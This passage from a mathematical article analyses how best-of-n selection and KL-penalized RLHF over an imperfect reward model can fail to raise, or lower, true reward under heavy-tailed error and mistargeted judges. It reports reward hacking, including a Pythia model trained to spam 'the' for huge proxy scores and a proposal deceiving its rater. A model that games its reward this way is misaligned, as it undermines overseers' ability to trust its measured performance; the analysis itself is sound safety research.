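The error falls like n^(−2) because the nearest of n draws typically lies at a distance proportional to 1/n from the correct answer, and the error is the square of that distance. The exponential factor represents coverage, or how often draws land near the correct answer. If the correct answer is 3 standard deviations from the mean, the error is about 8,100 times larger than if it is at the mean. For non-normal distributions, if the density near the correct answer shrinks in proportion to the distance from it raised to the power β, the error falls like n^(−2/(1+β)).

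With a wrong target, best-of-n eventually returns answers very close to μ_R, so the error tends to (μ_R − μ_T)² instead of zero. Whether it first falls below that limit depends on the direction of the mistake. Let f be the density of answers at μ_R. Putting a normal distribution into the paper's formula for large n gives

error ≈ (μ_R − μ_T)² + [1/2 − (μ_R − μ_T)(μ_R − m)/s²]/(f²n²).

If the bracket is negative, the error approaches its limit from below, so some finite n gives a lower error than unlimited sampling. This happens when the judge's target lies beyond the correct answer, as seen from m, and far enough that (μ_R − μ_T)(μ_R − m) exceeds s²/2. If the judge's target lies between m and the correct answer, the error approaches its limit from above, and extra samples still help at large n.

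As an example that is not in the paper, let m = 0 and s = 1, with the correct answer at 1 and the judge's target at 2. The average squared error is 2.00 for a single draw, falls to a minimum of about 0.42 at n = 6, then rises to 0.96 at n = 100 and approaches 1 as n grows further. The error falls at first because the draw nearest to 2 among a few samples tends to lie near the correct answer, and it rises later because, with many samples, the judge can pick a draw almost exactly at 2.

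### Softer selection

The condition that Halder and Pehlevan themselves give for a finite best n applies to a gentler rule than best-of-n. It picks each response with probability proportional to e^(score/T), where T is a temperature. At T = 0 this is best-of-n, and at very high T it ignores the score. Let t = T/(2s²), and define

- C₁ = s² + 2(m − μ_T)(m − μ_R)
- C₂ = C₁ + (m − μ_R)²

When t is much greater than 1, the part of the error that depends on n is approximately

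−(C₁/t)(1 − 1/n) + (C₂/t²)(1 − 1/n)(1 − 2/n).

The first term is the benefit of favoring higher scores, and the second is a penalty that grows as the judge's target moves away from the model's average answer. The sum is a quadratic in 1/n. If C₁ is positive and t is below t* = 3C₂/C₁, setting its derivative to zero gives a best n of

(4/3)·t*/(t* − t).

The paper also gives an approximation with 2 in place of 4/3, which doesn't follow from the expansion. When the temperature t is above t*, more samples always reduce the error, as long as the expansion holds. When the model's average answer is correct, t* equals 3(1 + (μ_R − μ_T)²/s²), so the further off the judge's target is, the wider the range of temperatures with a finite best n. The expansion assumes a high temperature, so these results don't give the best n for best-of-n itself.

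Under soft selection, a judge whose target lies somewhat beyond the correct answer is more useful than a perfectly accurate one. At a positive temperature T, selection moves the answer only part of the way from m towards the judge's target, and the overshoot compensates for this. The paper finds that the ideal overshoot grows with T. At T = 0 no compensation is needed, so the correct target is best.

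### The test on language models

Halder and Pehlevan compared their predictions with real language models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics word problems. Several models, including Llama-3-8B-Instruct, wrote step-by-step solutions, and two judges scored them from 0 to 10. One was Mistral-7B-Instruct, a general-purpose model prompted to give a score. The other was Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, a reward model trained to check each step of a solution.

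With the general-purpose judge, the error was lowest at a finite number of samples and, for a fixed number of samples, at an intermediate temperature. With the step-checking judge at low temperature, the error fell almost continuously as the number of samples n grew, roughly as a power law but more slowly than 1/n². Selecting with the step-checking judge raised Llama's accuracy from 77 to 87 per cent, while the general-purpose judge added only about one percentage point.

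These results agree with the theory's broad claim that it is worth drawing more samples with a good judge than with a poor one, but they don't test the theory's mechanism. A solution to a GSM8K problem is either correct or incorrect, so there is no distance from a target to overshoot, and when a judge adds only one point, any peak would be hard to see. The paper describes the experiments as qualitative support.

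### What correlation tells us about the top of the ranking

The correlation between proxy score and true reward determines the entire curve in the straight case, but it is badly misleading in the other two examples.

| Example | Correlation of S and R | Best n |
|---|---|---|
| Straight relation, r = 0.3 | 0.30 | no limit |
| Bent relation, z − z²/4 | 0.94 | about 30 |
| Judge's target at 2, correct answer at 1 | 0.96 | 6 |

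(The figure for the bent relation assumes that the score determines true reward exactly. Any further variation would lower the correlation without changing V(n).)

The bend barely affects the correlation because z and z² have zero covariance under a normal distribution. The term −z²/4 therefore adds a little variance to R but doesn't change its covariance with the score. Someone who fitted a straight line to a large random sample of responses would get −0.25 + z and predict V(1,000) = 2.99, but the actual value is 0.58. In the example with the wrong target, average true reward falls as the score rises throughout the top 18 per cent of the ranking, yet that example has the highest overall correlation in the table.

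There is one thing that a correlation does determine exactly, for any distribution without ties. Going from one sample to two changes V(n) by ∫ Q(u)·(2u−1) du, which is twice the covariance between true reward and proxy rank. Ranks are uniform between 0 and 1, with standard deviation 1/√12, so

V(2) − V(1) = (correlation of R with proxy rank) × (standard deviation of R)/√3.

If that correlation is positive, a second sample raises true reward on average, but a hundredth may still lower it. Within the top few per cent of the ranking, true reward can rise with score for one scorer and fall for another with the same correlation.

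## Bounded true reward with independent error

When true reward and error are both normal, V(n) rises without limit. But many true rewards have a ceiling, since an answer can't be better than correct and a judge's rating stops at 10. Suppose, then, that true reward R lies between a lowest value and a highest value r_max, and that the proxy score is S = R + ε, where the error ε is independent of R. A scorer like this makes the same kinds of mistakes on good responses as on bad ones. (Errors that vary more among bad responses have different effects, and so do rewards without a ceiling.)

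How V(n) behaves at large n depends on the upper tail of the error. It can rise to r_max, level off below it, or peak and fall back to the average true reward of a single draw.

### Two explanations for a high score

Suppose 20 per cent of the base policy's answers to a prompt are correct, with R = 1 for a correct answer and R = 0 for a wrong one. An answer that scores 10 is either correct with an error of 9 or wrong with an error of 10. Before we see the score, the odds that the answer is correct are 1 to 4. By Bayes' rule, seeing the score multiplies these odds by p(9)/p(10), where p is the density of the error.

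If the error is standard normal, an error of 9 is about 13,000 times likelier than an error of 10, so the answer is almost certainly correct. Under a Laplace error of scale 1 it is only 2.7 times likelier, which gives a 40 per cent chance that the answer is correct. Under a Student-t error with 3 degrees of freedom it is 1.5 times likelier, and the chance is 27 per cent. The same calculation at other scores gives these chances of a correct answer:

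| Score | Normal error | Laplace error | Student-t error, ν = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13% | 8% | 12% |
| 1 | 29% | 40% | 31% |
| 2 | 53% | 40% | 43% |
| 3 | 75% | 40% | 42% |
| 5 | 96% | 40% | 35% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 40% | 27% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 40% | 21% |

With the Student-t error, an answer that scores 2 is twice as likely to be correct as one that scores 100. To score 100, a correct answer needs an error of 99 and an incorrect one needs an error of 100. An error of 99 is hardly more likely than an error of 100, so a score of 100 is almost no evidence of whether the answer is correct.

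Bayesian statisticians knew this effect long before anyone applied it to language models. *Bayesian heavy-tailed models and conflict resolution*, a 2012 review by O'Hagan and Pericchi, collects proofs that a model with suitable heavy tails rejects one of two sources of information when they conflict strongly enough. In best-of-n, the sources are the score and the known range of true reward, and the score is the one rejected if its error is heavy-tailed.

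### The hazard slope

Gui and colleagues turn this comparison into a general rule using what they call the hazard slope,

ψ(t) = −(d/dt) log p(t),

which is the proportional rate at which the error's density falls at t. Integrating it gives

p(s−r)/p(s) = exp(∫ ψ(t) dt), integrating from s−r to s.

A response with true reward r needs an error of s−r to reach the score s, so this ratio is the likelihood of the score s at true reward r, relative to its likelihood at true reward zero. Each additional unit of true reward reduces the error needed by one unit, which at a high score multiplies the likelihood by about e^ψ(s).

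Suppose ψ(t) approaches a finite limit λ as t grows. Because R is bounded, the integral covers only a short stretch near s, where ψ is almost constant, so the weight tends to e^(λr). The average true reward at extreme scores therefore tends to

m(λ) = E[R·e^(λR)] / E[e^(λR)].

At λ = 0 every reward level has the same weight, so m(0) is the average of a single draw, V(1). The derivative of m(λ) is the variance of R under the new weights, which cannot be negative, so m rises with λ and approaches r_max as λ goes to infinity.

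If ψ(t) grows without limit, the weight of any lower reward level relative to a higher one shrinks to zero as the score rises, so only rewards close to r_max keep any weight. In each case V(n) tends to the calibration curve's value at the top rank, which gives three outcomes.

| Error | Hazard slope at large t | Its limit λ | V(n) tends to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, standard deviation σ | t/σ² | infinite | r_max |
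| Laplace, scale b | 1/b | 1/b | a plateau, m(1/b) |
| Logistic, scale b | close to 1/b | 1/b | a plateau, m(1/b) |
| Student-t, ν degrees of freedom | about (ν+1)/t | 0 | V(1) |
| Pareto, exponent α | (α+1)/t | 0 | V(1) |
| Log-normal, log-scale s | about (log t)/(s²t) | 0 | V(1) |

For right-or-wrong answers, the odds that the top-scored answer is correct level off at e^λ times the original odds as n grows. If 20 per cent of samples are correct and the error is Laplace with scale 1, the odds rise from 0.25 to 0.68, and accuracy levels off at 40 per cent. Halving the scale of the error raises this plateau to 65 per cent, and halving the scale again raises it to 93 per cent.

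Numerical integration gives the whole curve for the three errors in the example.

| n | Perfect scorer | Normal error | Laplace error | Student-t error, ν = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 4 | 59% | 38% | 35% | 34% |
| 16 | 97% | 56% | 40% | 40% |
| 64 | over 99.9% | 70% | 40% | 36% |
| 256 | over 99.9% | 80% | 40% | 30% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 86% | 40% | 26% |

The Student-t curve peaks at about 15 samples. At n = 16 it is within a percentage point of the Laplace curve, so a test that stopped there could hardly distinguish a scorer whose accuracy will hold from one whose accuracy will fall by a third. (The three errors have standard deviations of 1, 1.41 and 1.73, so the scorers aren't equally accurate overall. Matching them would change the numbers in the table, and the height of the Laplace plateau, but not which curve rises, levels off or falls.)

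### The same result for firms

In *When More Selection is Worse*, Denrell, Liu and Le Mens (2017) found these outcomes in a model of competing firms. Each firm had high or low skill, with equal probability, plus a luck term that stayed fixed for its lifetime. In every period, new firms replaced the worst-performing tenth. With normally distributed luck, the share of high-skill firms kept rising. When luck followed a Student-t distribution with one degree of freedom, the share rose at first and then fell back towards one half, and firms that had survived 100 periods were less likely to be skilled than firms that had survived 20.

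They also prove that, among firms above a performance threshold, the share with high skill returns to its starting value as the threshold rises if and only if luck is "long-tailed". Luck is long-tailed if, for any fixed y, the chance that it exceeds c + y divided by the chance that it exceeds c tends to 1 as c grows. Student-t, Pareto and log-normal distributions are all long-tailed.

Best-of-n has no fixed threshold, but the second-highest score in the sample acts as one. Given only that score, the winner is a random draw from the base policy's responses that score above it. The second-highest score grows without limit as n grows, so under long-tailed error the winner's average true reward also returns to V(1).

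The decline disappeared when Denrell and colleagues redrew every firm's luck each period, even with the same Student-t distribution, because a firm then had to pass many separate tests to survive. A reward model that always gives a response the same score corresponds to fixed luck, so scoring the response again wouldn't help.

### Heavy-tailed scores are not the problem

The three outcomes depend on the tail of the error, measured on a scale where the score is true reward plus independent error. We can't determine this tail from the scores alone. Replacing every score S in the normal example with e^S makes the scores heavy-tailed but keeps their ranking, so V(n) still increases to 1.

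For right-or-wrong answers, the ratio of the density of correct answers to the density of wrong answers at a given score stays the same under any such rescaling. Gui and colleagues show that the limit of this ratio at high scores determines the limit of V(n), with no assumption about how the error arises. If the ratio grows without bound, accuracy tends to 100 per cent, and if it tends to 1, accuracy returns to V(1).

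Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada start from the same two distributions in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (preprint, October 2026). They treat best-of-n as a contest between the highest-scoring correct answer and the highest-scoring wrong one, and point out that results can improve steadily even when the overall score distribution is heavy-tailed. Independent error is the special case in which both distributions have the same shape and the correct answers' scores are shifted upwards.

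### When the curve is certain to rise

A density is log-concave if its logarithm is concave, or equivalently if its hazard slope never falls. Normal, Laplace and logistic densities are log-concave. If the error has a log-concave density, V(n) never falls as n grows, whatever the distribution of true reward.

To prove this, let f = log p and compare the responses that score s with those that score s + d, where d > 0. Moving to the higher score multiplies the share of responses with true reward r by p(s+d−r)/p(s−r), up to a factor that doesn't depend on r. The logarithm of this ratio is f(x+d) − f(x), where x = s−r. Because f is concave, this difference does not increase as x grows, so it does not decrease as r grows. The higher score therefore shifts weight towards higher rewards, so average true reward cannot fall as the score rises, and V(n) cannot fall as n grows.

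Economists use the same fact when they model noisy signals. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) calls this shift towards higher values the monotone likelihood ratio property. It states that a signal with independent additive noise has this property if and only if the noise is log-concave.

Gui and colleagues prove that no weaker condition on the error guarantees a rising calibration curve for every reward distribution. Suppose R takes only two values, a and b = a + d. At score s, the log odds of the higher value are a constant plus f(s−b) − f(s−a). If average true reward never falls with the score, this difference never falls either, so f(x+d) − f(x) never rises as x increases. Suppose that is true for every step length d. Comparing the steps that start at x and at x + d then gives

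f(x+d) ≥ [f(x) + f(x+2d)]/2,

and a continuous function with this property is concave. So for every error that isn't log-concave, some two-valued reward has a calibration curve that falls somewhere.

This proof concerns the calibration curve Q. A small dip in the middle of Q may not appear in V(n), so the proof leaves open whether a slightly weaker condition would be enough for V(n). But if Q dips at the top of the ranking, V(n) also falls at large n, because it then moves in the same direction as Q does at the top.

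With Student-t error, expected true reward falls at the highest scores. The error's hazard slope rises until the error reaches √ν times its scale, then falls. In the example with ν = 3 and scale 1, the slope peaks at an error of 1.73, and the chance that an answer is correct peaks at a score of 2.30.

Even a rare heavy-tailed component eventually makes V(n) fall. Suppose the error is Student-t for a randomly chosen share η of responses and normal for the rest. At extreme scores, nearly all the responses come from the Student-t group, so V(n) returns to V(1) however small η is, though this takes many samples to show. The earlier bound on the effect of a hidden defect also holds here, with η in place of the top share d. If η is one in 10,000 and reward lies between 0 and 1, the rare errors change V(100) by less than 0.01.

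### Why best-of-n never does worse than a random draw

If the error is independent of the true reward, a heavy tail in the error can remove the whole benefit of selection, but it cannot make best-of-n worse than returning a single response. None of the papers cited here contains the following proof.

Let u be the proxy rank of a random response. The formula for V(n) as a weighted average gives V(n) = n·E[R·u^(n−1)]. Since u is uniform between 0 and 1, the average of u^(n−1) is 1/n. Therefore

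V(n) − V(1) = n·E[R·u^(n−1)] − n·E[R]·E[u^(n−1)] = n·Cov(R, u^(n−1)).

Let g(r) be the average of u^(n−1) among responses with true reward r. These responses score r + ε, and independence means that ε has the same distribution for every r. Raising r therefore raises the whole distribution of scores and cannot lower any rank, so g never falls as r rises. The covariance of R with u^(n−1) equals its covariance with g(R). If R′ is an independent copy of R, that covariance is half the average of

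(R − R′)·(g(R) − g(R′)).

The two factors never have opposite signs, so the covariance is not negative and V(n) is at least V(1).

The proof assumes that R has a finite mean, but it doesn't require an upper bound on R or make any assumption about tails. If the error's density is positive everywhere and true reward is not constant, g is strictly increasing, so every n ≥ 2 gives a higher expected true reward than a single draw.

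Gui and colleagues say that under heavy-tailed error, V(n) peaks at a finite n if some n does better than a random draw. With independent error, n = 2 already does, so heavy-tailed error always causes a peak.

For right-or-wrong answers, Yano and colleagues note that a second sample raises expected accuracy exactly when P, the probability that a random correct answer outscores a random wrong one, is above one half. If a share μ of answers is correct, the gain is μ(1−μ)(2P−1). Under independent error, P is above one half if the error's density is positive everywhere, because both answers draw their errors from the same distribution and the correct one's true reward is one point higher. In the normal example, P is 0.76, and the second sample raises accuracy from 20 to 28 per cent.

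In *When is Goodhart catastrophic* (2023), an essay on how optimizing a proxy can fail, Thomas and Kwa say they didn't look for cases where optimization drives true utility to minus infinity, because their independence assumption rules them out. For best-of-n, the covariance formula gives a much higher floor of V(1).

The floor also gives a test of whether the scorer's error is independent of true reward. If V(n) is below V(1) at some n by more than sampling noise could explain, the error is not independent. The scorer described earlier, whose top 1 per cent of responses are worthless, fails this test from n = 69 onwards.

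### How quickly each limit arrives

With **Laplace error**, expected true reward reaches its plateau fastest. Once the best-scored answer scores above r_max, its expected true reward equals the plateau exactly. In the example, 24.7 per cent of answers score above 1, so the chance that none of n answers does is 0.753^n. At n = 16 this chance is about 1 per cent, so further samples add almost nothing to expected true reward.

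**Normal error** gives improvement that never stops but becomes very slow. For right-or-wrong answers one point apart, Gui and colleagues show that the remaining error rate shrinks roughly like

e^(−√(2 log n)/σ).

Yano and colleagues obtain the same leading term from extreme-value theory, the study of how maxima behave in large samples. They describe convergence under normal scores as polynomial, but here it is slower than any fixed power of n, because √(log n) grows more slowly than log n. A perfect scorer's error rate falls exponentially. In the table above, each fourfold increase in n under normal error removes about a third of the remaining wrong answers.

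The selected sample's true reward approaches r_max even more slowly when true reward is continuous. If true reward is spread evenly up to r_max, the shortfall at large n is about σ/√(2 log n). Halving the shortfall requires raising n to its fourth power, for example from 100 samples to 100 million.

**Heavy-tailed error** brings V(n) back towards V(1) at a speed that depends on ν. At an extreme score s, the hazard slope is about (ν+1)/s. When λ is small, m(λ) is approximately V(1) + λ·Var(R), so the average true reward exceeds V(1) by about (ν+1)·Var(R)/s. Let s_n be the size of error that one response in n exceeds. The winner's score is of this order, and averaging over its exact distribution gives

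V(n) − V(1) ≈ (ν+1)·Γ(1+1/ν)·Var(R)/s_n,

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. For a Student-t error, s_n grows like n^(1/ν), so the remaining benefit shrinks like n^(−1/ν).

The factor n^(−1/ν) depends strongly on ν. At n = 512, it is about 0.08 for ν = 2.5 and 0.81 for ν = 30. With ν = 30, V(n) must eventually return to V(1), but 512 samples are too few to show it.

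Gui and colleagues checked the formula for ν = 3 with half of all answers correct. The true benefit was 0.81 of the predicted benefit at n = 100, 0.95 at n = 1,000 and 0.99 at n = 10,000. These ratios correspond to accuracies of about 66, 58 and 54 per cent, so even at n = 10,000 best-of-n is slightly more accurate than a single draw, which is right 50 per cent of the time.

### The phase map

Gui and colleagues simulated 54 combinations of error and correlation to see which of these effects appear at practical values of n. True reward was uniform between −√3 and √3, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. They used nine kinds of error, each scaled to give six correlations between score and true reward, from 0.5 to 0.95. For each combination, they drew 20,000 sets of 512 responses and measured V(n) at 18 values of n up to 512.

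A combination counted as falling only if its drop from the peak to n = 512 had a 95 per cent interval entirely above zero, after allowing for the number of values tested. By this standard, 24 combinations fell, 20 were still at their highest at n = 512, and 10 were plateaus or otherwise unclear.

| Error | Results across the six correlations |
|---|---|
| Normal | all rising |
| Laplace | no falls; five unclear plateaus and one highest at n = 512 |
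| Student-t, ν = 30 | all rising |
| Student-t, ν = 10 | no confirmed falls; on the border between rising and falling |
| Student-t, ν = 6, 4, 3 and 2.5 | falls at all six correlations for every ν |
| Proportional to true reward | all rising |

The last row isn't a case of independent error, because the size of its error depends on R. In the other 48 combinations, true reward fell in 24, rose in 14 and was unclear in 10. In a repeat of all 54 with right-or-wrong answers, half of them correct, it fell in 28, rose in 7 and plateaued in 19.

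These simulations follow the assumed model exactly, so they check the mathematics but aren't evidence about real reward models. They also show that a finite test can easily mislead. With Student-t error at ν = 30, V(n) looks just as it does with normal error up to n = 512, but it must eventually fall. Some Laplace curves peaked slightly in the simulated data, but log-concavity rules out a real peak, so those peaks were sampling noise.

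For ν of 6 or less, a higher correlation delayed and shrank the falls but didn't prevent them. With ν = 2.5, the peak moved from n = 12 at a correlation of 0.5 to n = 32 at 0.95, and the later drop shrank from 0.50 to 0.30 standard deviations of true reward. At a correlation of 0.95, the error's standard deviation is only a third of the reward's, so the misleading scores lie further up the ranking and best-of-n needs more samples to reach them.

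Once the error is at least as large as the range of true reward, making it larger mainly lowers the peak and hardly changes the n at which it occurs. With half of all answers correct and error scales of 1 and 3, Gui and colleagues calculate a best n of 5 for ν = 1, 11 for ν = 3, and between 22 and 24 for ν = 5. With a smaller error, at ν = 6 and a correlation of 0.95, the simulated peak was at n = 128 and the later drop was only 0.018 standard deviations, which a simulation with a tenth as many sets would probably have missed.

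## True reward and error that are both unbounded

When true reward has a ceiling, as in the simulations by Gui and colleagues, the tail of the error alone determines V(n) at large n. Some true rewards have no practical ceiling, such as the profit from a trading strategy, where a few strategies earn far more than the rest. A very high score can then come from an exceptionally good response or an exceptionally large error, and V(n) at large n depends on which is more likely.

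Thomas and Kwa studied this competition in their 2023 essay and its technical appendix, *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart*. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) restated the theorems and added experiments. The setting is again S = R + ε, with the error ε independent of the true reward R.

### From a threshold to the best of n

The theorems don't mention n. They keep every response that scores above a threshold t and describe the average true reward of those responses as t rises. To apply them to best-of-n, let H(a) be the average true reward among the top share a of scores. The second-highest score in the sample again acts as the winner's threshold, and the share of responses above it has density n(n−1)·a·(1−a)^(n−2). Therefore

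V(n) = ∫ H(a) · n(n−1)·a·(1−a)^(n−2) da, integrating from 0 to 1.

The average share above the second-highest score is 2/(n+1), which shrinks to zero as n grows. If H(a) has a limit as a goes to zero, finite or infinite, V(n) has the same limit. The threshold theorems therefore give the limit of V(n), but not how large n must be for V(n) to get close to it.

### Very light-tailed error

The first theorem assumes that R has a finite mean and no upper bound, and that

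P(ε > t+1) / P(ε > t) → 0 as t grows.

Then the average true reward of responses scoring above t grows without limit, and so does V(n). The theorem makes no other assumption about the tail of R.

For the proof, pick any level c and compare two groups of responses, those with R below c and those with R above c + 1. To score above t, a response in the first group needs an error of more than t − c. For a response in the second group, an error of t − c − 1 is always enough. Among the responses that score above t, the first group's size relative to the second's is therefore at most

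[P(ε > t−c) / P(ε > t−c−1)] × [P(R < c) / P(R > c+1)].

The first factor goes to zero by assumption and the second is fixed, so the first group becomes negligible. Extremely bad members of that group can't pull the average down either, because selecting for high scores favors the group's better members. The average therefore ends up above c, whatever the value of c.

Normal error meets the condition, but Laplace error doesn't, because its ratio stays at e^(−1/b). If R is normal with standard deviation σ and the error is Laplace with scale b, the plateau formula from the bounded case still works and gives σ²/b. With σ = b = 1, V(n) levels off at 1 even though R is unbounded. Kwa and colleagues say in their abstract that utility can be arbitrarily high when error is light-tailed, which is too broad for best-of-n. Their theorem includes the stricter condition.

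### Error with a much heavier tail than the reward

The second theorem has three assumptions besides independence:

- R has a finite mean.
- The error is subexponential, which means that P(ε₁ + ε₂ > t)/P(ε > t) tends to 2 for two independent errors. When the sum of two such errors is very large, one of them is almost always responsible for nearly all of it. Student-t, Pareto and log-normal errors qualify.
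- For some p > 1, t^p · P(R > t)/P(ε > t) tends to 0. The reward's tail must be thinner than the error's by more than a factor of t.

Then the average true reward of responses scoring above t tends to E[R], and V(n) returns to V(1).

The proof compares the chance of passing the threshold at reward r with the chance at reward 0. That ratio is P(ε > t−r)/P(ε > t). The proof then splits the possible rewards into four ranges, using a cutoff h that grows slowly with t:

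- **R below −h.** These responses are rare, and selection makes them rarer.
- **R between −h and h.** The error's tail is so flat that the ratio is close to 1, so selection hardly changes the distribution of R here.
- **R between h and t − h.** Reward and error must both be fairly large, which is much less likely than one very large error. Even multiplied by t, the most that R can be here, this probability is negligible compared with P(ε > t).
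- **R above t − h.** The reward is large enough to explain the score almost by itself. These responses add about t·P(R > t)/P(ε > t) to the average, plus a similar term, and the third assumption sends both to zero.

Only the second range contributes in the limit, and its average is E[R].

If R has the heavier tail instead, the theorem applies with R and ε swapped. The average error then approaches its ordinary mean as t rises. Since the score still exceeds t, the average true reward must grow roughly as fast as t.

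Thomas and Kwa call the return to E[R] "catastrophic Goodhart", after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. A reader of the 2023 essay objected that ending up where one started isn't a catastrophe. Thomas and Kwa answered that the name echoes "catastrophic forgetting", in which a neural network loses one skill while learning another, and that ending up back at the base model may itself be bad. They also prove in their appendix that when error is independent, selecting by a threshold, like best-of-n, never brings average true reward below E[R].

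### An example with Pareto tails

Let R and ε both be at least 1, with P(R > t) = t^(−α) and P(ε > t) = t^(−β). A smaller index means a heavier tail. At a high threshold, nearly every selected response has either a very large reward or a very large error, so the average true reward is approximately

[α/(α−1)] · (t^(−β) + t^(1−α)) / (t^(−β) + t^(−α)).

The factor α/(α−1) is the average of a single draw. The rest depends on the gap between the two indices:

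| Tails | Average true reward as t grows |
|---|---|
| Reward heavier (α < β) | grows in proportion to t |
| Error heavier, gap under 1 | grows like t^(1−(α−β)) |
| Error heavier, gap exactly 1 | tends to twice the average of a single draw |
| Error heavier, gap over 1 | returns to the average of a single draw |

Exact integration gives the values below for indices of 2 and 4. The second column shows the n at which the average share above the second-highest score equals the share kept.

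| Share kept | n | Reward index 4, error index 2 | Reward index 2, error index 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 1.33 | 2.0 |
| 10% | 19 | 1.66 | 6.2 |
| 1% | 199 | 1.52 | 20 |
| 0.1% | 1,999 | 1.39 | 63 |
| 0.01% | 19,999 | 1.35 | 200 |

With the heavier-tailed error, V(n) peaks at a few tens of samples and then loses nearly all of its gain. If the tails are swapped, so that true reward has the heavier one, V(n) keeps growing.

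When the gap is under 1, V(n) rises without limit as n grows, but the typical winner becomes no better than a random response. Suppose the reward has index 2.5 and the error has index 2. Among responses that score above 10,000, the average true reward is about 167, a hundred times the average of a single draw. But only about one in a hundred of these responses has a very large reward, and the others are ordinary responses with huge errors. Whether extra samples are worthwhile therefore depends on whether the user cares about the average or about the single answer they receive.

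### Negative correlation among the top scores

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) studies the same model but measures the correlation between score and true reward among the top-scoring responses. For power-law reward and error, both with indices above 2, it reports that this correlation becomes negative when the error has the thicker tail, and then approaches zero from below as the selected share shrinks.

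When a power-law error with index β exceeds a large value x, it does so by x/(β−1) on average. A response with a lower reward needs a larger error to pass a given score threshold, so it also tends to overshoot the threshold by more. Among the responses that pass, those with the highest scores therefore tend to have lower rewards.

The paper states this result for every error tail thicker than the reward's, but its proof covers the sign only when the indices differ by more than 1. When the difference is smaller, the constant in the paper's formula changes sign and the correlation is positive. This agrees with the paper's calculation that expected reward keeps growing in that case.

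El-Mhamdi and Hoang call a negative correlation "strong" Goodhart and describe further optimization as harmful. It is harmful compared with selecting less strictly, but if reward and error are independent, it can't be worse than not selecting at all. The harm can also take a very large sample to appear. In one of their examples, the reward has index 6, the error has index 2.5, and the error's standard deviation is 1/256 of the reward's. The harm appears there only when selection keeps about one response in four million.

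### The best-of-n simulation

Kwa and colleagues also tested best-of-n on artificial data. They drew R from a normal distribution or a Student-t distribution with 10 degrees of freedom, scaled to a standard deviation of 2. They drew the error from one of five distributions: normal, Student-t with 3 or 5 degrees of freedom, log-normal, and Lévy, whose tail is so heavy that it has no finite mean. All the errors except the Lévy had a standard deviation of 1, so in those cases most of the variation in the score came from true reward. They varied n from 1 to 65,536 and averaged 100 trials.

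| Error | Reported result |
|---|---|
| Normal | V(n) rises throughout, for both rewards |
| Log-normal, Student-t (3 or 5) | in five of six combinations, V(n) rises, then starts to fall at around n = 100 to 1,000 |
| Student-t (5), with Student-t (10) reward | V(n) peaks at around n = 100,000 |
| Lévy | V(n) never goes significantly above zero, the average of a single draw |

The peak locations are rough because an average over 100 trials with a standard deviation of 2 has a standard error of about 0.2. The reported peak near n = 100,000 is beyond the largest n tested, so the data can't establish the claimed decline after it. In the Lévy case, independence guarantees some benefit from a second sample, but the experiment couldn't distinguish that benefit from zero.

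The paper describes the falling curves as consistent with its second theorem, but one of them isn't an example of it. A Student-t reward with 10 degrees of freedom has a power-law tail, which is eventually heavier than any log-normal tail. With log-normal error, V(n) must therefore eventually rise again and grow without limit. If the error is a standard log-normal variable rescaled to a standard deviation of 1, the reward's tail becomes heavier than the error's only at probabilities below 10^(−60). The final rise therefore happens only at values of n too large to use, and it would be a mistake to choose n based on the limit.

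### Best-of-n compared with KL-penalized training

Kwa and colleagues mainly study training with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which changes the model itself to raise its average proxy score, usually with a penalty on the KL divergence from the base policy. They prove that if the proxy scores are heavy-tailed, some policies have an arbitrarily high average score and a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero. These policies produce extreme-scoring responses slightly more often and otherwise behave like the base policy. If true reward is light-tailed, they hardly improve it.

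For example, suppose the scores follow a Pareto distribution with index 3 and minimum 1, which has a mean of 1.5. Raising the probability of a score above 10,000 from one in a trillion to one in a thousand lifts the mean to about 16.5, with a KL divergence of only 0.02. Best-of-2 has a divergence of 0.19 but lifts the mean only to 1.8.

Training may not find such a policy, but the paper demonstrates a case where it did. The researchers trained a small language model, Pythia 1B, on a reward with an added heavy-tailed bonus for the word "the". The trained model wrote text full of "the" and got proxy scores above a billion.

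Best-of-n can't exploit rare responses in this way, because it makes no response more than n times as likely as the base policy does. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, a preprint dated August 2026, turn this limit into a bound. They assume that the score's tail satisfies

P(|S| ≥ t) ≤ 2·exp(−(t/K)^θ)

for some positive K and θ. Values of θ below 1 allow heavy tails, but not power laws such as Student-t or Pareto. Under this assumption, best-of-n raises the expected proxy score above the base policy's by at most an amount of order (log n)^(1/θ). The preprint concludes that best-of-n avoids the severe form of catastrophic Goodhart.

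The bound limits how much the proxy score can be inflated. It doesn't involve true reward, so V(n) can rise, stay flat or fall while the bound holds. Applying the bound to R instead of S would only put a ceiling on V(n). Suppose R is normal and the error has a Weibull tail with θ = 1/2, which falls like e^(−√t). The bound holds and the expected score grows no faster than (log n)², but by the second theorem V(n) still returns to V(1) as n grows, so the whole benefit of selection is lost.

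### Is independence a reasonable assumption?

The main objection in the discussion of the 2023 essay was that real errors depend on quality. A proxy is usually chosen because it works in ordinary cases, and in unusual ones it may be unrelated to quality or opposed to it. For example, an expert can judge most research proposals fairly well, but a proposal could earn a high rating by deceiving the expert, and that error isn't random noise added to the proposal's merit. Another reader objected both to assuming that reward and error are independent and to treating the score as their sum. One of the essay's authors answered that the sum is true by definition, since the error is defined as the score minus true reward.

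Kwa and Thomas agreed that independence is a strong assumption, but expected similar results under weaker ones, such as error that is light-tailed at every level of true reward. Kwa later found a counterexample, which also appears in the 2024 paper. In it, true reward R is standard normal. Responses with R between −1 and 1 have normal error with mean zero and variance 4, and all other responses have no error. The error is light-tailed and averages zero at every level of R, but true reward no longer grows without limit, because a very high score almost always comes from the middle group, the only one with error.

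The paper gives the limit in this example as 0, but it is 1. Within the middle group the error is normal and independent of R, so selection pushes R towards the group's maximum, just as in the bounded case. The counterexample is still valid, because V(n) would grow without limit if the error were independent and normal with the same variance. The example also shows that removing the errors from the best responses can make selection worse.

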